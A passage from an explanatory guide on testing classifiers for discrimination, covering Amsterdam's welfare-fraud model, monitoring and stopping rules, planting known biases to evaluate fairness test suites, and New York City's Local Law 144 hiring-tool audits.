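| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 4.0 points |
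| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | 18.0 points |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | −6.3 points |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. This measure is practical for a system in use because it requires only the outcomes of flagged cases. But it makes the gap look small. By the city's records, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. With a five-point tolerance, the model passes on the city's measure but fails badly on the one in the third row.

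Whether these gaps are statistically significant also depends on sample size. The smallest group consistent with the non-Dutch percentages is 345 people, of whom the model wrongly flagged 61. If the group was that small, the four-point gap falls just short of significance, no matter how many Dutch applicants there were. The 18-point gap would be significant even if there were only as many Dutch applicants as non-Dutch ones.

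Amsterdam found that its model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that they erred in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

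To repair the model, the city reweighted its training data, about 3,400 past investigations. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases deserved investigation, each deserving non-Western case would count as 50/60 of a case and each other non-Western case as 50/40. The weights would be reversed for Western cases, so that deserving cases made up 50% of each group's weighted total. This makes the model less likely to rely on inputs that act as proxies for nationality.

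The repair almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also worsened the disadvantage for parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing nationalities overall would not protect women with a migration background. The results the city later gave Lighthouse Reports covered eight single attributes and no combinations, so they don't show whether he was right.

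In 2023 the city used the repaired model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The model's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, dates the pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.) The model was now biased against different groups. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, while the first version had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing whom to send.

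The difference between the training cases and real applicants helps to explain the extra flags. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that 50% of the training cases and 7% of real applicants deserved investigation, and that nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 in the training data. Among real applicants, the odds are 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, a chance of about 9%. To flag only applicants with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

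In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

### Whether chance could explain the reversal

Neither account gives the number of men and women in the pilot, so as a rough calculation, suppose there were 800 of each and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model wrongly flagged 18.3% of them, a gap of 3.3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9. That gap is not significant at the 5% level, and its 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 6.4 points. The men's rate would have to be about 18% or higher for the gap to be significant. The apparent bias against women could therefore easily be due to chance.

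The reversal is somewhat harder to dismiss, because the first test had pointed the other way. If that test was as large as the pilot and had similar rates, the change is about 2.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change that large about 4% of the time. Lighthouse Reports examined eight attributes, though, so one such change would not be very surprising. Most of the attributes reversed, but they overlap, so their reversals aren't separate evidence.

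There are also good reasons to expect a real change. Reweighting pushed the model towards flagging more Western applicants and fewer non-Western ones, and could have overcorrected on new data. The people in the pilot applied at least a year after those in the first test. Investigators decided which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. A real shift by nationality seems likely, but the result for women is best treated as unresolved.

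The city did not need to settle this question before deciding to stop. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted another 12 months of testing. The city needed about 2,000 men and 2,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.3 points, and a year at the pilot's pace would have supplied them. But a year of live testing would also have led to needless investigations. The city could instead have collected the same scores while caseworkers made the decisions without seeing them.

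Stopping did not end the bias either, because the work went back to the caseworkers, who had biases of their own.

### A monitoring procedure

**What to log.** For every case, the bank should record:

- the date, the inputs and the version of the classifier;
- the score, the threshold in force and the classifier's output;
- what staff did with the output, and why;
- the final decision and, later, the outcome;
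- the protected attributes and how the bank obtained them, in a separate file that staff making decisions cannot open.

The bank should also record who changed a threshold and why, and keep the data behind each test. When Amsterdam reran its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data.

A lender could estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them. A welfare office can likewise check a random sample of unflagged applications by the same standard it uses for flagged ones.

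The bank should test after every change to the classifier, the threshold or the staff's instructions, and otherwise as often as the number of applicants allows. Suppose 800 men and 800 women apply each month, and the bank approves about 20% of each group. The monthly gap in approval rates then has a standard error of two percentage points. Testing every month at the 5% level would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A Bonferroni correction for the twelve tests would prevent most false alarms but raise the cutoff to 5.7 points, so a true gap of four points would go unnoticed for about five months on average.

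A running total, a standard tool in factory quality control, is quicker. Each month the tester adds the gap minus two points, resets the total to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes five. Gaps of 4, 5 and 3 points give totals of 2, 5 and 6, so the alarm comes in the third month, although no single gap was large enough to raise it alone. A second total tracks gaps in the other direction. If there is no true gap, these settings give a false alarm about once in 30 years.

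Small subgroups take longer to test. A subgroup that makes up 5% of these applicants has 80 people a month, so it takes five months to reach the about 400 people needed to find a five-point gap.

**Which subgroups to follow.** The bank should list these in advance:

- any group with a gap before release, such as Black women in the police test;
- both sides of every repair, since Amsterdam's correction may have moved the harm from non-Dutch applicants to Dutch ones;
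- groups that the repair did not consider, such as parents;
- combinations that include a group already at a disadvantage;
- groups that complain, even if they are too small for a reliable estimate.

Once or twice a year, the tester can search again for the worst-treated subgroup and add any new findings to the list. They should confirm each finding on later applicants before acting on it.

**What should stop the system.** The bank should fix the rule before release, while nobody yet has results to defend:

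| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole 90% interval is within the tolerance | Continue |
| The interval crosses the tolerance | Let staff decide without seeing the output, keep recording it, and set a deadline for more data |
| The deadline passes and the result is still unresolved | Stop if a wrong decision does serious harm |
| The whole interval is outside the tolerance | Stop, or move to a threshold that passes |
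| Someone has changed the threshold or the classifier without a new test | Return to the last tested version |

An alarm from the running total should trigger a full test. An organization can also stop using the classifier without waiting for proof that it discriminates. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks.

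The stopping rule also has to stay in force when the people who use the system complain. Police chiefs raised their threshold for a good reason and dropped the change within a month. The bank should name one person outside the lending department who can lift a stop, but only with evidence that the classifier now passes. It should also test the process that would replace the classifier, to find out whether stopping would make decisions fairer.

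## Judging whether a test suite could have found discrimination

A test suite is the full set of tests someone runs on a classifier. The most direct way to check whether a suite could find discrimination is to plant a known bias in a classifier and see whether the suite detects it.

### Planting a known bias

Suppose the bank has 20,000 applicants, 1,000 in each of 20 districts. In every district, half are women, and a fifth of each sex are over 60. The original classifier approves everyone above a certain income. Incomes have the same distribution in every group, so it approves 60% of each.

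The tester copies the classifier and adds a rule that women over 60 in two of the districts need a much higher income, which only 20% of applicants have. The rule affects 200 women, and the altered classifier approves 40 of them instead of 120. It treats everyone else as before. The suite tolerates group gaps of up to five percentage points. The counts below are expected values, and a real sample would vary a little.

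**Single-attribute test.** The classifier passes on both sex and age:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | |
| Women | 10,000 | 5,920 | 59.2% | 0.8 points |
| 60 or under | 16,000 | 9,600 | 60% | |
| Over 60 | 4,000 | 2,320 | 58% | 2 points |

Even if the rule refused all 200 women, the gaps would be only 1.2 and 3 points, and the rule would still pass. This test therefore cannot detect bias against these women alone, however strong.

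**Subgroup search.** The result depends on which attributes the search combines and on the smallest group it allows. Suppose it can also use one or two districts at a time:

| Search | Worst group found | Rate | Gap from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and age only | Women over 60 | 56% | 4 points |
| With districts, minimum size 10% | Women over 60, tied with everyone in the two districts | 56% | 4 points |
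| With districts, minimum size 5% | Women of all ages in the two districts | 52% | 8 points |
| With districts, minimum size 1% | Women over 60 in the two districts | 20% | 40 points |

The classifier passes the first two searches. It fails the third, but four-fifths of the women in the flagged group were treated normally. Only the last search finds the planted bias, and only because the tester included the district, an ordinary input.

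That search compares about 1,900 groups. After a Bonferroni correction, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 18 points in a group of 200. It finds the 40-point gap easily but would usually miss a 10-point gap.

In a pair test on sex alone, the tester switches the sex on all 20,000 applications. The decision changes for the 80 women whom the new rule turned down and for 80 men over 60 in the same districts, whose incomes are high enough for a man but not for a woman. The causal discrimination score is 160/20,000, or 0.8%. In a random sample of 100 applications, there is a 45% chance that no decision changes.

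In the pair test on sex and age, the tester tries every combination of sex and age group. The decision changes for anyone in the two districts whose income falls between the two limits, whatever their own sex and age. That is 40% of 2,000 people, so the score is 4%. The chance of finding no such case in 100 applications falls to 2%.

Both pair tests can reveal the bias, but a suite that tolerates scores of up to 5% would still pass the classifier. The starting applications also matter, because if they all describe people aged 35, switching only the sex never changes a decision.

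A different planted bias could reverse these results. Suppose most of the 200 women receive a widow's pension, hardly anyone else does, and the added rule uses the pension instead of sex and age. Both pair tests then give a score of zero because they leave the pension unchanged. The subgroup search still finds the low approval rate. A tester should therefore plant several kinds of bias:

1. Write down each one in advance, including whom it harms, by how much and through which inputs.
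2. Measure the affected group directly to confirm that the bias is present. This matters most when the tester plants it in the training data, because the classifier may not learn it.
3. Have someone who does not know about the planted biases run the suite without changing it.
4. Record whether the suite raised an alarm and whether it named the right group.
5. Run the suite on unaltered copies too. A suite that fails every classifier would find every planted bias.
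6. Weaken each bias until the suite misses it.

The tester should report the suite's detection rate with its uncertainty. If the suite finds 18 of 20 planted biases, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. That estimate applies only to biases like those the tester thought to plant.

### Measures of adequacy

Researchers have used planted bias to compare tests. In *fAux*, Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) built synthetic data by taking the outcome from one real dataset and the protected attribute from another. They paired records so that the outcome and the attribute were linked, and used a setting between 0 and 1 to control how strongly. Because they knew how they had made each record, they could calculate which people a classifier trained on the data treated unfairly.

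They scored each test by its average precision, which is 1 if the test ranks every unfairly treated person above everyone else. These are some of the results for one pair of datasets. "Joined" means that the inputs from the two datasets sit side by side, and "blended" means that they are multiplied together:

| Test | Bias 0.5, joined | Bias 1, joined | Bias 1, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the worst-treated similar person | 0.400 | 0.820 | 0.576 |
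| FlipTest, which generates a counterpart for each person | 0.880 | 0.633 | 0.433 |
| fAux, basic version | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.311 |
| fAux with rescaled gradients | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.978 |

fAux, their own test, trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. It flags a person if the changes that most affect this prediction also affect the classifier's decision. The basic version was nearly perfect on joined data and poor on blended data, so a planted-bias test on only one kind of data could have been very misleading.

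fAux also became less reliable as the bias weakened. At a bias level of 0.25 or below, it was hardly better than guessing. Subtle discrimination is where a tester most needs help, so this limit matters more than the high scores in the table.

Akinola (2025), in *Fairness Adequacy Test for Machine Learning Systems*, a master's thesis, adapts a method called mutation testing. Software engineers use it to check a test suite by making small faults in a program and counting how many the suite detects. Akinola makes small changes to the data or the steps that prepare it, such as removing records or shuffling labels, and measures how far a fairness gap moves. A change counts as detected if the gap moves by more than

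average movement + 1.5 × standard deviation,

where both figures describe the movement that random resampling produces on its own. The adequacy score is the share of changes detected.

In the bank's example, suppose resampling moves the age gap by 0.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit is 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.45 points. The planted bias moved the age gap by two points, so it counts as detected, even though the bank's suite would have passed the classifier. A high adequacy score therefore shows that a measure responds to faults, but not that the suite's threshold would catch them. If chance movements follow a bell curve around zero, about 9% of harmless changes would also exceed the limit, causing false alarms.

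A simpler measure is the diameter of a test set, which describes how widely its cases are spread. Akinola uses it as a baseline. A varied set of applicants is useful, but the single-attribute test missed the bias even though the bank's 20,000 applicants covered every district, age group and sex.

None of this shows that a suite with a higher adequacy score finds more discrimination in classifiers that organizations use. Castiglione and colleagues point out that real data do not record who suffered discrimination, so they could not measure precision there. On those data, they checked only whether each test gave higher scores to a model trained without a fairness correction than to one trained with it. Akinola's research questions concern planted faults in census and COMPAS data. A convincing study would score many suites before release and then compare the scores with the discrimination that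 investigators later found. For now, missing a planted bias is good evidence that a suite would miss real discrimination, but finding it is weaker evidence that the suite would catch real discrimination.

### The bias audit in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers can use some hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other factor, or uses to overrule a human conclusion.

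The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

One of the rule's sample audits covers 2,571 applicants with these results, among others:

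| Group | Selected | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic men | 90 of 205 | 43.9% | 0.841 |
| Hispanic women | 82 of 190 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only the last ratio is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women make up 0.7%. Without them, every ratio in the sample is above 0.8. The summary must still give an omitted group's number of applicants and selection rate, and explain why the group was omitted, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. That ratio would be weak evidence for or against discrimination, because selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90.

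The sample's table by race also contains an error that a reader can catch. It gives a selection rate of 50% for Hispanic applicants overall, which is impossible because the rates for Hispanic men and women are both below 44%. The correct rate is 43.5%, which lowers the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to 0.84.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 18 of whom are men. The auditor reports a ratio of 1.00, but women are only 0.11 times as likely as men to get an interview. In a comment on the draft rule, listed on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the audit company Holistic AI warned that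 some patterns of scores could make this measure misleading.

*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. They do not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. If a hiring tool had the same bias that was planted in the bank's classifier, the audit would report a ratio of 0.99 for women and no result by age. The rule also does not require auditors to check whether the tool rejects more good candidates from one group, run pair tests or give confidence intervals. It sets no failing ratio, and it does not require employers to change anything after a bad result.

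### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, so testing by sex alone would have missed them.

Many applicants had no recorded race or sex. This was true in 83% of the audits, and in several the missing applicants far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed in turn that all the missing applicants belonged to each group. If x people are missing, a group's selection rate must lie between

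selected/(applicants + x) and (selected + x)/(applicants + x).

The city's sample audit includes 250 applicants whose group is unknown. If all of them were Black men, the rate for Black men could be anywhere from 95/476 (20%) to 345/476 (72%). If the rate for white men stays at 52.2%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.38. Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if the unknown applicants all belonged to one group, which is unlikely. Spreading them in proportion to the known applicants lowers the figure to 28%.

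Some audits had no chance of finding discrimination because their test data contained none. The rule allows artificial test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports used such data. In some cases, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Even an audit based on real records may reveal little about the employer that posts it, because the auditor can pool records from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by different companies, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor reported a failure.

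### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. The researchers also suspected that employers were withholding bad results, since a published audit could be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The published ratios may therefore look better than those of hiring tools in general.

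The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right department. These calls were much like a planted bias, since the staff knew how a working system should have handled them.

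The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and is paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but those audits would still leave out age.

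The EU's AI Act is broader but does not set a particular fairness measure or pass mark. It treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine the training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a bank would need to check which date now applies.

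### Why companies test less than researchers do

The interviews by de Souza Santos and colleagues help to explain why tests in companies are thinner than those in papers. The 22 professionals worked on four projects: a sign language translator, models for the energy industry, language models for education, and face recognition. They described five obstacles:

- **Data.** They had too few examples of some groups to test them properly.
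- **Time.** Pressure to release features left little room for testing. One participant said that it had prevented the team from investigating some bias issues in depth.
- **Tools and measures.** They lacked software and clear measures designed for fairness testing.
- **Knowledge.** Some teams had little experience of testing AI, and participants thought that a lack of diversity made some biases harder to notice.
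- **Opaque models.** Unexpected outputs were hard to explain or control.

The participants' methods overlapped with those in research. One participant changed shirts, positions and features of people's hands in images to reduce bias, which resembles making the inputs for a pair test. But the measures they named were mostly accuracy, precision and recall, which show a gap between groups only if the team calculates them separately for each group.

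Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, and professional testers played a limited part. Several participants said they had not thoroughly tested how their models would respond to large changes in the data, such as different lighting. The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes and all took place at one company, so they can identify obstacles but not show how common each is elsewhere.

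Companies also get less help from research after they release a model. *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering* (Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 135 studies and found 55 relevant to preparing data and 51 to checking a model, but only six to maintaining a model in use.

### Questions to ask about a fairness report

Someone judging a report can ask these questions without running any tests:

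| Question | Failure that the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Which planted biases did the suite find, and which did it miss? | The suite could not have failed the classifier, as with random scores in New York. |
| Who chose the fairness measure, and did they choose it before seeing the results? | The measure makes the gap look small, as Amsterdam's did. |
| Where did the test cases come from? | The data describe other employers' applicants, or people who could not exist. |
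| How many people had no recorded protected attribute? | The missing people could turn a pass into a failure. |
| Which combinations did the tester examine, and which did they leave out because of size? | The classifier treats a small subgroup badly, such as women over 60 in two districts. |
| How many people were in each group, and what is the minimum detectable gap? | "No significant difference" means only that the sample was small. |
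| What were both groups' rates before and after any repair? | The repair closed the gap by treating the favoured group worse. |
| Does the classifier receive the protected attribute, and which inputs could be proxies? | The classifier passed a pair test that it could not have failed. |
| For a text classifier, how many decisions did neutral edits change? | The tester mistook instability for discrimination. |
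| How did the tester learn the true outcomes, including those of people whom the classifier refused? | The records are biased, or the test covered only accepted applicants. |
| Is the threshold in the test the one in use? | The classifier passes at one setting and runs at another, as the police face search could. |
| Do the results include the final decisions? | Staff create a gap after the classifier has finished, as in the DUO case. |
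| Which result would have stopped the release, and who could have stopped it? | Nobody has to act on a bad result, as under Local Law 144. |
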